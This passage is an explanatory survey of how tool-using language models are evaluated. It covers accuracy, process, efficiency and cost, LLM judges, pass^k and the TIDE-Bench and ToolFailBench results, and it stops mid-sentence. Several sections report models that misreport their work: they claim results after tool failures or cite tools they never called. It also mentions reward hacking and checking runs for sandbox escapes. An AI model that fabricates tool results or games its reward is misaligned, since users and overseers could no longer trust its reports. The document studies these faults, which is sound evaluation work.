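# Evaluating Tool-Using Language Models: Answers, Process, Necessity and Cost

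## What a tool-using model does and what can be measured

A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large collections of writing to predict how a passage continues. Further training enables it to answer questions, hold a conversation or write software. Many models now do this work with the help of tools, which are other programs such as search engines, code interpreters and databases. A tool can supply what the model lacks, such as a recent fact, an exact calculation or a customer's order record. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a method of scoring) report final-answer accuracy, which is how often the system ends with the right answer. Some researchers also measure how the system reached its answer and the resources it used.

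A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" may split into "un", "believ" and "able". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, until the text is complete. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can produce different text each time. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a chain of thought.

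That procedure does not involve looking anything up. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, giving the tool's name and its arguments, which are the inputs the tool needs. The software around the model, called the scaffold, recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The request and its result together make up one tool call.

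Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists them as separate parts, with the scaffold as the additional software that connects a model to particular tools. For scoring, the name matters less than how much this software decides. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as controlling what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the run ends. The same model can therefore score differently in two scaffolds, so a benchmark result describes the model and scaffold together.

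### One run, step by step

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a short run by Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The question was when Sara Duterte, then vice president of the Philippines, resigned from the political party Lakas-CMD. The model first wrote a thought, a few sentences saying that it needed a date and would search for one. It then made the call by writing the argument "Sara Duterte resignation Lakas-CMD" between markers that open and close a search request. The scaffold detected the markers, read the argument, passed it to the search program and added the result to the end of the text, between two markers of its own.

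The result held two snippets. One, dated June 12, 2023, reported that Duterte had announced her resignation on May 19. The other, dated May 20, 2023, gave the day as Friday, May 19. With all of this in its input, the model compared the snippets in its second thought, found no conflict and worked out the full date. Its final answer, May 19, 2023, matches the reference answer. Neither snippet gives the full resignation date, so even in this easy case the model had to reason a little to get the year from the date stamps.

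A trajectory is the full ordered record of such a run, including the model's text, its tool calls, their results and the final answer. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model solves a problem by alternating its own reasoning with tool calls, so that each result feeds the next step. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, write this as a loop over a state (x, H, E), where x is the problem, H is the history so far and E is the condition of the sandbox, an isolated environment in which code can run. If the model writes plain text, the loop adds it to the history. If the model writes code, the sandbox runs it and returns an observation, such as a printed number or an error message. After an action a and an observation o, the state becomes (x, H + a + o, E′). The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns. Their sandbox keeps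 its variables between calls, so later code can build on earlier results.

Runs differ considerably in how closely they connect tool calls to reasoning. Cheng and colleagues compare two runs on a problem that calls for Burnside's lemma, a formula for counting arrangements when those related by a symmetry, such as reflection, count as the same. The first model worked entirely in text until it reached 2420/32, or 75.625, which is impossible because a count must be a whole number. It ended with a single Python call that repeated the faulty assumptions and rounded the fraction down to 75, the wrong answer. The second model, which the team had trained to mix short calculations into its reasoning, used each result in the next step and reached the correct count, 88.

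These are small examples. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) collected 800 trajectories on 100 research tasks, with about 73,000 tool calls in total and an average of 92.3 steps per run. Few people will read many records of that length closely, which is probably one reason evaluators so often score only the final answer.

### Four things to measure

An outcome measure depends only on the end result of a run, while a process measure depends on the steps of the trajectory. Anthropic illustrates outcomes with a system that books flights. The system may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

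Li and colleagues measure four things. The first is answer quality: whether the final output is correct or, where no single output is correct, how good it is. This is what many users are paying for. But *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), discussing software-writing systems, objects that a success rate mixes together the ability of the model, the quality of the scaffold, the reliability of the tools and the difficulty of the setting. A developer cannot tell from a low score which of these to fix.

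A process is reliable when its steps support the answer. This includes whether the written reasoning leads to the answer and whether the answer is grounded, meaning that something the tools returned in that run supports it. An answer can be correct without being grounded, for example when a search returns nothing useful and the model relies on what it learned in training.

Economy of tool calls relates the quality of an answer to the number of calls used to produce it. A correct answer does not show whether every call was needed. Li and colleagues print a second run by Qwen3-4B in which the model was asked how many whole numbers have a square root greater than 2 and less than 3.5. The model listed all eight, from 5 to 12, before it called Python, which printed 8. The call had some value as a check but added nothing to the answer.

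Cost covers tokens, time and money. It rises only loosely with the number of calls, because one call may return two lines and another fifty pages, and the scaffold adds each result to the text that the model must process at every later step. A run without any calls can also use many tokens if the model reasons at length. Time includes the wait for outside programs, and money depends mostly on tokens, plus any fees the tool's owner charges.

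An evaluator who keeps only the final answers can compute only the first of these measures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, since averages alone are not enough.

### Language models as judges

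The cheapest way to grade an answer is with a program that compares its text to a reference answer. Exact match accepts only an answer identical to the reference, while F1 measures how many words the two share. Both give a lower score to a correct answer that is worded differently. If the reference is 93.5 and the model writes 93.5%, exact match marks the answer wrong.

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured how much this matters. They marked 1,288 answers from eight models by hand and compared their marks with the automatic scores. The correlation with the human marks, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. They also tested three LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's answer or trajectory. Each judge received the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and the source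 passage. The judges' average correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.65 to 0.85.

A judge can also use more categories than right and wrong. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had a model grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names him is correct, one that adds Virgil van Dijk as a possible second scorer is incorrect even if it hedges, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. They read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

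Open-ended work, such as a research plan, may have no reference answer. The judge then uses a rubric, a written list of criteria and the points for meeting each one.

Model judges also make mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that the order of two answers can affect a judge's verdict and that judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. It also cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that matched a human panel only weakly, so a consistent judge may still be wrong. Ho and colleagues looked for self-preference on short factual answers and found none. The bias probably depends on the task and is weaker when the judge has a reference answer to compare against. Anthropic notes that model graders cost more than code and can give different verdicts on the same answer. Both Anthropic and the International Network recommend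 checking a judge against human graders.

### TIDE-Bench

TIDE-Bench, an eight-task test that Li and colleagues released in May 2026, is a useful example because it includes all four kinds of measure.

| Task | What the system has to do | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems | Share correct, by LLM judge |
| MATH | Solve competition problems | Share correct, by LLM judge |
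| Omni-MATH | Solve olympiad-level problems | Share correct, by LLM judge |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions | Share correct, by LLM judge |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that join several facts | Share correct, by LLM judge |
| SQuAD v2 | Answer questions, or recognise that they have no answer | Share correct, by LLM judge |
| ExpoDesign | Plan a small experiment from a vague brief | Rubric score, 1 to 5 |
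| Interaction | Serve a simulated online shopper | Dialogue score, 0 to 5 |

The first six are existing sets. To drop questions that a model can answer without help, Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on each set without tools and kept the 500 questions with the lowest scores. This cut HotpotQA from 7,405 questions and SQuAD v2 from 11,873. The screen has two weaknesses. It scored the question-answering sets by F1, so a question could seem hard because the model answered it correctly in unusual words. Qwen3-4B is also one of the systems tested, so it is evaluated on questions chosen partly because it had failed them.

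The other two tasks are new. In ExpoDesign, the system receives a short research brief without the title, authors or address of the paper it is based on. It searches for evidence, runs small checks in code and returns a structured plan with hypotheses, baselines, preliminary results and limitations. Interaction has 100 scripted scenarios, including complaints and after-sales requests. A fixed model plays the customer for up to ten turns and sees only the conversation. The system under test can search products, check stock, look up orders and store policies, and calculate prices.

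The evaluation covers eight models: Qwen3 in three sizes, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and Search-R1 and Tool-Star, which were trained specifically for tool use. Liu's notes of November 2026 list GPT-6 Astra among the leading models, so these eight belong to an earlier generation. All eight request tools through the same plain-text markers, because some open models lack a built-in format for calls. The scaffold allows at most five code calls per run and three calls to any other tool.

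Each system runs twice on the six question sets, once with tools and once without, and the difference in accuracy is the tool gain. Some of any gain could come from extra room to reason, because the output limit is 2,048 tokens without tools and 4,096 with them (3,072 for Qwen3-8B). ExpoDesign and Interaction run only with tools.

For answer quality the judge is Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and so from none of the families under test. The process measures are mechanical. One tests whether the reasoning text supports the final answer, and the other, tool supportedness, whether the tool results contain the answer or share enough of its words. In the Duterte run the exact string "May 19, 2023" appears nowhere in the search results, although each part of it does, which is the sort of case that the looser word test is for. For economy, Li and colleagues divide the quality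 score q of each run by its number of calls c and average over the runs that made at least one call:

tool efficiency = average of q/c over all runs with c > 0

A correct answer after two calls therefore scores 0.5, and the average excludes runs without calls. To measure resource use, they record calls, running time and, where they can count them, tokens.

### Four runs with the same answer

Suppose that a system with a search tool answers the same question four times: in what year did the Harwick Bridge open? The bridge, the runs and their figures are invented to make it easier to compare measures. All four runs give the correct answer, 1931.

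| Run | Searches | What happened | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | The search returned a page with the year, and the model reported it | 1,200 |
| B | 0 | The model answered from memory | 300 |
| C | 7 | The first search returned the year, and the model searched six more times | 9,000 |
| D | 2 | Both searches returned errors, and the model wrote that it had found the year | 1,500 |

Final-answer accuracy is 100% for every run. Run C used thirty times as many tokens as Run B to reach the same year. In Run D the year was a lucky guess, but the user sees only the last message and cannot tell it from the answer in Run A. TIDE-Bench would not have produced Run C in this form, because its scaffold allows at most three searches.

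## What final-answer accuracy measures and what it leaves out

Whether the equal scores of the four Harwick Bridge runs should bother someone who has to choose a system depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Final-answer accuracy depends only on the last output of a run.
2. Runs that differ in ways users care about can therefore get the same score.
3. Differences of this kind are common.
4. They change which system a person should choose or trust.

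Few people dispute that final-answer accuracy depends only on the last output. They mostly disagree about how common the differences it misses in how models reach their answers are, and whether those differences matter once the answers are right.

### The evidence behind each premise

Final-answer accuracy depends only on a run's last output, because the grading program compares that output, such as "1931", with a reference answer and receives nothing else from the run. The graded result can also be a change to a database. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting application. Its grading program compares the changes a run made to the database with the changes the task required. This covers more than the closing message, but two runs that reach the same final database by different steps still get the same mark.

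Two assistants with the same final-answer accuracy can differ in ways users care about. Suppose each receives 100 questions about a company's leave policy. Assistant X answers 80 correctly and writes that it could not find the answers to the other 20. Assistant Y also answers 80 correctly, but gives wrong answers to the other 20 in the same confident tone as the correct ones. Both score 80%, but an employee planning a long absence would be much safer with Assistant X.

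*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in commercial scaffolds on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Without internet access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 46, but their errors differed. Astra wrongly rejected two of its remaining four problems as impossible to solve, while Opus's errors included a false conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. A physicist can go back to a problem that the system left unsolved, but a plausible wrong result is harder to notice. Opus also used about nine times as many tokens as Astra.

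*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of checking answers, was the concern people raised most often. This is good evidence that users worry about reliability, but it does not show how much accuracy they would give up for a more dependable system.

A single pair cannot show that such differences are common, because that takes measurements over many systems and tasks. Cheng and colleagues provide a well-documented case. They were looking for a teacher, a model whose trajectories a smaller model would learn to imitate, and compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with MiniMax-M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, on three sets of competition mathematics.

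| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on HMMT 2025 | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy on IMOAnswerBench | 77.3% | 76.3% |
| Problems with at least one tool call | 99.7% | 66.4% |
| Response length (tokens) | 21,600 | 27,400 |
| Length of each piece of code (tokens) | 137 | 325 |

GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of code and built on earlier results. MiniMax-M2.7 often wrote no code, and when it did write code, it tended to produce a longer program that started from scratch. Cheng and colleagues give one set of behaviour figures per model, not per competition, so the gap in tool use on AIME 2025 alone may be larger or smaller.

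Rabanser and colleagues ran a broader study, testing 15 models on two benchmarks. They measured consistency over repeated runs, robustness to rewording and tool faults, and predictability, which depends on whether a system's stated confidence matches its results. Accuracy rose over 24 months of model releases, but these scores improved only slightly. Part of their consistency score penalises a system for taking a different route each time, though they accept that this variation may be harmless in creative work. Kim, Park and colleagues (*Beyond the Final Answer*, 2026) also found marked differences between the trajectories of systems with similar published accuracy. I would not put a percentage on how common such differences are from this evidence, but several teams have looked for them and found them.

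The last premise requires a decision that changes when someone looks beyond accuracy. Cheng and colleagues faced one when choosing between two teacher models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, which were nearly tied on accuracy. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen3 model on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. The copy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's trajectories scored higher on a further set of competition problems, and its responses averaged 37,200 tokens, compared with 68,300 for the other copy. They chose GPT-OSS-120B.

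Later in the same project, the version of a model with higher accuracy proved a worse starting point for further training. The team saved a larger model after 1, 8 and 16 rounds of training on the teacher's examples, then continued training each version with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The 16-round version had higher single-attempt accuracy than the 8-round version, but its further training collapsed, as did that of the 1-round version, while the 8-round version stayed stable. Because these were decisions about training, they are weaker evidence about which system a customer should buy.

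### How much the score depends on the scorer

The argument so far treats the accuracy figure itself as sound. Often it is not, because someone has to decide which answers count as correct. Li and colleagues scored the same answers to SQuAD v2, the TIDE-Bench set in which some questions have no answer, both by exact match and by LLM judge. These are the results for four of their eight systems, all without tools:

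| System | Exact match | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.072 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.096 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.078 | 0.702 |
| Search-R1 | 0.084 | 0.546 |

Of 500 answers from Qwen3-4B, exact match accepted 39 and the judge accepted 351. The two measures also rank the eight systems differently. GPT-4o has the highest judge score but ties for the lowest exact-match score, while Search-R1 ranks last with the judge and third by exact match. The exact-match ranking is unreliable because it depends on so few accepted answers (36 for GPT-4o, 48 for Qwen3-8B), but a reader who saw only the exact-match scores would not know this.

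The gap is unusually wide here because the F1 screen kept only questions on which Qwen3-4B's answer shared no words with the reference answer, so the model's exact-match score was bound to be low again. A lenient judge could also widen the gap. The hand-marked comparison by Ho and colleagues suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than exact match, though 0.702 could still be too high.

Without tools, the same model scored 0.49 on 500 MATH problems in the screening stage and 0.938 on the same problems in the main results. The screening allowed up to 8,192 tokens of output and removed most of the randomness from the model's choice of words. The main test allowed 2,048 tokens, left some randomness in and used the LLM judge. The longer limit should have helped in the screening, so the scorer is the likelier cause of the difference, but Li and colleagues changed the scorer and the settings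 together, so their effects cannot be separated. The difference is 224 problems, while the best of the eight systems without tools beat Qwen3-4B by 24 problems in the main results.

The same problem occurs with newer models and harder questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine 308 cases from six physics benchmarks that graders had marked wrong. The physicists blamed the question or the reference answer in 194 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 19. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the program comparing them gave the model no credit.

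Corrections can also change how models compare. On PHYBench, one of the six sets, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. With a better grader and 13 flawed questions removed, they scored 89.9% and 90.2%. The removals favour GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat, because Ansari and colleagues had the physicists examine only questions it had failed. Such an audit also tends to push scores up, because nobody looks for wrong answers that the grader accepted.

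Even careful experts can make mistakes in answer keys. Chandra and colleagues initially counted several more errors against Astra than in their final results. When they went back to the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra. With internet access, Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. An automated check after the runs also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the team widened the key to accept the models' choices.

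Reports of accuracy should therefore name the scorer and settings, and readers should be wary of small differences between systems. Accuracy is still useful despite these faults, because people can correct an answer key or replace a grader. But even a perfect grader would not measure what the score leaves out by design.

### Succeeding on every attempt

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a system succeeds every time on the same task. An airline's system can have a high average and still fail a customer on a request it handled correctly the day before. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this consistency. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work such as programming, where a test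 can identify a successful attempt.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass^k = p^k  and  pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 0.9 chance of being right on each independent trial, its chance of being right on all eight trials (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, while its chance of being right at least once (pass@8) is almost 1.

In practice nobody knows p, so the evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes c. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

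pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 2, there are 15 all-successful pairs out of 28, so pass^2 is about 0.54. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96.

Figures from E-Bench show why cubing an average can mislead. The best model there, Kimi-K3 from Moonshot AI, attempted each task three times. It succeeded in 73.8% of attempts, with a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%. If every task had been equally hard, an average of 73.8% would imply a pass^3 of about 40%. The actual figure is higher because successes cluster on particular tasks. For 323 tasks the three percentages work out as follows:

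| Successes in three attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 190 |
| 2 | 52 |
| 1 | 41 |
| 0 | 40 |

On 93 tasks, the result depended on which attempt the user got. Three attempts are also a small sample. A model that succeeds on a task 80% of the time will pass all three about half the time, so it is probably less reliable on some of the 190 tasks than its results suggest.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different formula, (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 0.64 if nine in ten runs succeed and 0 if half do. A task that always fails scores 1, the same as a task that always succeeds, because the formula measures only whether results repeat. The score is therefore useful alongside accuracy but misleading on its own.

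Both formulas measure only the consistency of outcomes, because they need only a pass or fail mark from each run. A model that answers the Harwick Bridge question correctly from memory in all eight runs has a pass^8 of 1, although it never looked anything up. A system that reached the right result by breaking the same rule in every run would also score 1. Repeating the runs does not correct for a bad grader either, since a grader that rejects a correct answer because of its wording may do so in all eight.

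### The case for scoring outcomes alone

Many people who build these systems think that the end result is the right thing to score, and they have good reasons.

The simplest argument for final-answer accuracy is that users want results. Someone who asks a system to book a flight wants a seat on the right plane and is unlikely to ask how many databases the system consulted. If two systems both make the booking, the traveller may well be indifferent between them, and scoring one lower would reflect the evaluator's preferences rather than the traveller's.

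There are also usually many good ways to do a task. If a job needs five independent look-ups, the system can make them in 120 equally good orders, and a grader that accepts only one reference order would reject the other 119. Anthropic reports from its own testing that checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It advises that grading what the agent produced is often better. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises developers not to enforce a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks. Kim and colleagues, who favour grading trajectories, examined a benchmark with one reference trajectory per request. They found other valid trajectories for the same requests and concluded that listing them all would be prohibitively expensive.

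Outcomes are often easier to measure well than process. Chandra and colleagues rewrote problems so that each answer became a number or a series of numbers, to avoid errors from an LLM judge. They also chose answers that a model could not guess or look up. A correct answer to such a question is strong evidence that the work behind it was correct, so a separate process score would add little and would introduce another grader that could make errors.

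The last reason is that a developer who rewards particular steps may get those steps without the intended benefit. Cheng and colleagues gave no reward for calling tools, partly because the size of such a reward is hard to set and partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward without doing what the developer wanted. They rewarded correct answers to very hard problems, and their 30-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from the teacher's examples, reached 99.2% on AIME 2025 with tools.

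### Replies

The complaint about fixed paths is correct, but it applies to only one kind of process measure. An evaluator can check whether any tool result supports the answer, or whether the system opened records it had no permission to open, without prescribing an order of steps. For complex tasks, Google itself suggests having an LLM judge decide whether the steps the agent chose solved the problem successfully and safely. Google calls this an outcome-based check, but by the definitions used here it is partly a process measure, since the judge has to look at the steps.

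Anthropic's advice also leaves room for checks on process. Its sample grading scheme for a refund request checks that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, stayed within ten turns and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The guide recommends reading transcripts as well, and the company does not take a score at face value until someone has done so. Outcome checks can be too rigid too. In one of the guide's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

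The point about what users want is stronger, and evaluators can partly address it by improving the outcome check. If an agent adds the correct song to a playlist but also deletes another playlist, a grader that reads only the agent's closing message will miss the deletion. E-Bench's exact database comparison should catch it. Such checks can cover much of what users care about, but they miss actions that don't change the database, such as reading a customer's private record or telling the customer something that no tool result supported.

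A correct answer is better evidence of sound work when it is hard to guess or remember. The correct long decimal answer to an unpublished physics calculation is strong evidence, but a correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence because random guessing is right half the time. Many everyday questions are also fairly easy to guess, or have answers that the model may remember from training.

Even if a benchmark shows that a system is right 90% of the time, a user without the answer key can't tell from that score whether a particular answer is right. A link to the source of a fact, or the calculation behind a total, helps the user judge that. This seems to me the best reason to look beyond the final answer, though it is weaker where a person can easily check the result, for example by running a program's tests.

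Teams that score only outcomes still look at trajectories. Chandra and colleagues reported a separate score for runs without internet access. That score is valid only if no run got online, so they searched the trajectories for escapes and found none. Cheng and colleagues used response length as well as answer scores to decide when to stop training on the teacher's examples. Both teams used trajectories to check or steer their work, but not to calculate the reported accuracy. That may be enough for a test with reliable answer keys and answers that are hard to guess.

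## Whether tool calls are correct and their results are used

To score the steps of a run, a developer must first decide what counts as a fault. A tool call can go wrong at any point between the decision to make it and the sentence that reports its result. The table lists six faults, with examples from the invented question about when the Harwick Bridge opened. The system has a search tool and a calculator, and the correct answer is 1931.

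| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| No call when the question needs one | The model gives a year from memory |
| Wrong tool | The model opens the calculator |
| Wrong arguments | The model searches for "Harwick Tunnel" |
| Failed execution | The search returns an error |
| Result ignored | The search returns 1931 and the model answers 1913 |
| Result misreported | The search returns only the year and the model adds an exact day, as if the search had given it |

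Run D has two faults, failed execution and a false report, but its lucky guess earns full marks. Accuracy would not expose the false report even if the guess were wrong, because it gives an invented value and an honest report of failure the same mark, as *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) therefore tests only the report. Each task starts from a tool failure that the model can see, and the score depends on whether the final message claims more than the evidence supports.

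Some tool calls fail without an error message. The checklist in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, includes empty results, cut-off responses and calls that appear to succeed but run only in part. If a tool returns only half of a table, a model can report that result accurately and still give the user an incomplete answer.

### Counting the faults

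*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often several of these faults occur. It has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 need a tool, and the other 250 are controls, such as questions about how a concept works, which the model should answer without one.

In the tasks that need a tool, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one the model probably remembers. If the training data suggest a share price of about $180, for example, the tool returns $247.83, and the final answer reveals which figure the model used. The model has one opportunity to call a tool. It then writes its answer without further calls. Each response gets a single label, and the labels give these rates:

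- Tool-skip rate: the share of the 750 tasks on which the model made no valid call.
- Result-ignore rate: the share of the 750 on which it made the call but did not use the returned data.
- Output-fabrication rate: the share of the 750 on which it made the call and added invented data.
- Clean tool-use rate: the share of the 750 on which it called the right tool and used the result.
- Unnecessary-tool-use rate: the share of the 250 controls on which it called a tool anyway.

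The first four add up to 100%. Three of the six faults have no rate of their own. Both LLM judges that help assign labels count a call to the wrong tool as a skip. They also grade arguments from 0 to 3, but these grades do not produce a separate failure label. Failed execution does not occur, because the simulated tools always work.

Soni tested 19 models in the first half of 2026, before the current leading models came out. These are the results for six of them, in per cent:

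| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary use (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

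Grok-4.3 had the highest clean-use rate, though its lead over the next two models is within or close to the margin of error. For almost every model, the most common fault was a missing call rather than a misused result.

Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same clean-use rate, but over 750 tasks Qwen skipped about 149 calls and ignored about 5 results, while Claude skipped about 117 and ignored about 33. The scaffold can detect a missing call and ask the model to try again. An ignored result is harder to catch because the record shows a successful call. A developer with good monitoring might therefore prefer Qwen.

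Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result on 30.4% of all tasks that needed a tool, but it made a valid call on only 79.4% of them, so it ignored about 38% of the results it received. Its skip rate also seems odd, because it called tools on nearly every control question, where none was needed. It probably tried to call a tool on most of the tasks it "skipped" too, but chose the wrong one or wrote an invalid request. If so, a separate rate for wrong tools would be more useful here than the combined one.

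Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls on these tasks. Several of their answers still cited a tool as the source and gave plausible figures, which a user could easily mistake for real results.

The labels come from a majority vote of a fixed program and two LLM judges. Like exact match, the program can mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded differently, and the two judges together overruled it in 8.4% of cases. When the program alone assigns the labels, Qwen3.6-27B has a clean-use rate of 76.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 73.1%, but this gap disappears under the majority vote.

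### When the tool is wrong

Soni's prompt for the finance tasks instructs the model to treat a tool's value as the truth, even if it contradicts what the model remembers, so the test measures how reliably a model defers to its tools. Real tools sometimes return false values, and it is a mistake to defer to them when they do.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from three tools (web search, a code executor and a second language model). On average, the models adopted the corrupted result in 68.0% of cases for web search and in more than a third for each of the other tools. They often abandoned correct answers they had given without tools. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) found that plausible errors in tool results cut the success of GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 percentage points on 118 data tasks.

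Like ToolFailBench, these experiments give a model a tool result that contradicts its memory. Adopting the result is correct in one test and wrong in the other, and often the model can't tell which from the result alone. A high clean-use rate is therefore good evidence about a system with dependable tools but weak evidence about one that searches the open web. The finance prompt allows a sensible compromise, in which the model reports the returned value and then adds that it looks wrong. Giving credit for such warnings would help distinguish models that examine results from models that copy them.

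### Checking an answer against the tool results

An evaluator can also start from the final answer and check whether anything in the run supports it. *Orbit AI* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about company information, calls this faithfulness and scores it separately from correctness. An agent that reports missing evidence can give a faithful but incorrect response if the question was answerable. A response can also contain the right value alongside unsupported claims.

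TIDE-Bench has two checks of this type. Reasoning–answer consistency compares the answer with the model's own reasoning, but Li and colleagues publish no scores for it. Tool supportedness measures whether the answer, or enough of its words, appears in the tool results. In mathematics, it also accepts an equal number in another form. Averaged over the eight systems, the supportedness scores were 0.66 on HotpotQA, 0.64 on SimpleQA, 0.52 on GSM8K, 0.43 on MATH, 0.31 on SQuAD v2 and 0.26 on Omni-MATH.

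A model can score low without having invented its answer. For the unanswerable questions in SQuAD v2, a retrieved passage rarely contains the words "no answer". In mathematics, the model may use code to calculate one quantity correctly and then finish the problem in text, so the final number never appears in a tool result.

Text matching also passes answers that it should reject. Suppose a search returns the sentence "The bridge missed its planned opening in 1931 and opened three years later." The answer 1931 would pass because the sentence contains it, while the correct answer, 1934, would fail. Short numbers are a particular problem, since an 8 can appear almost anywhere in a page of results.

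The scores can also depend on very few runs. GPT-5.4 has a supportedness of 0.31, but it made only about 36 calls in 3,000 runs (0.012 per run). It could not have scored 0.31 if runs without calls had counted as unsupported, so the score must describe at most a few dozen runs.

An LLM judge is better than word matching at checking whether an answer agrees with a tool's output, because it can understand negative sentences and simple calculations. But it still compares the answer only with the text the tool returned. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) examines the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into text for the model. If the formatter describes the result misleadingly, an answer that repeats the description will pass a grounding check. These checks can therefore show that a model reported its evidence accurately, but not that the evidence was true.

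### Scoring steps without a single correct sequence

Valid runs can differ in more than the order of their calls. *EnvFactory* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, gives the example of an optional argument, such as how many search results to return. Its training score therefore combines the match with a reference sequence and the match with the correct final database, then subtracts a penalty for length:

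R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

R_traj measures the match with the reference calls, R_state measures the match with the correct database, P_length is the length penalty, and α and γ are weights. This score reduces the penalty for valid routes that differ from the reference but doesn't remove it. With α at 0.5 and no length penalty, a run that reaches the correct database by a valid route scores 0.75 if its calls half match the reference, while a run that follows the reference scores 1.

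An LLM judge can also assess the whole trajectory. *AgriGym* (2026), a test of farming advice, uses one because an expert's answer specifies what the advice should be but not how the system should reach it. The judge scores the answer from 0 to 4 and the process from 0 to 6.

A judge can apply an arbitrary preference even without a reference sequence of calls. *CanvasAgent* (2026), which covers image creation and editing, instructs its judge to accept any sensible order of calls but to give the lowest process score, zero, to every run with exactly one call, even if the final image looks good. The stated reason is that a single call shows no checking or refinement.

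### How TRACE works

Kim and colleagues designed TRACE to score trajectories without any reference sequence. It divides a run into steps. At step t the model writes a thought, chooses a tool a_t, gives it an input i_t and receives an output o_t. TRACE stores the last three as a piece of evidence and collects them in an evidence bank:

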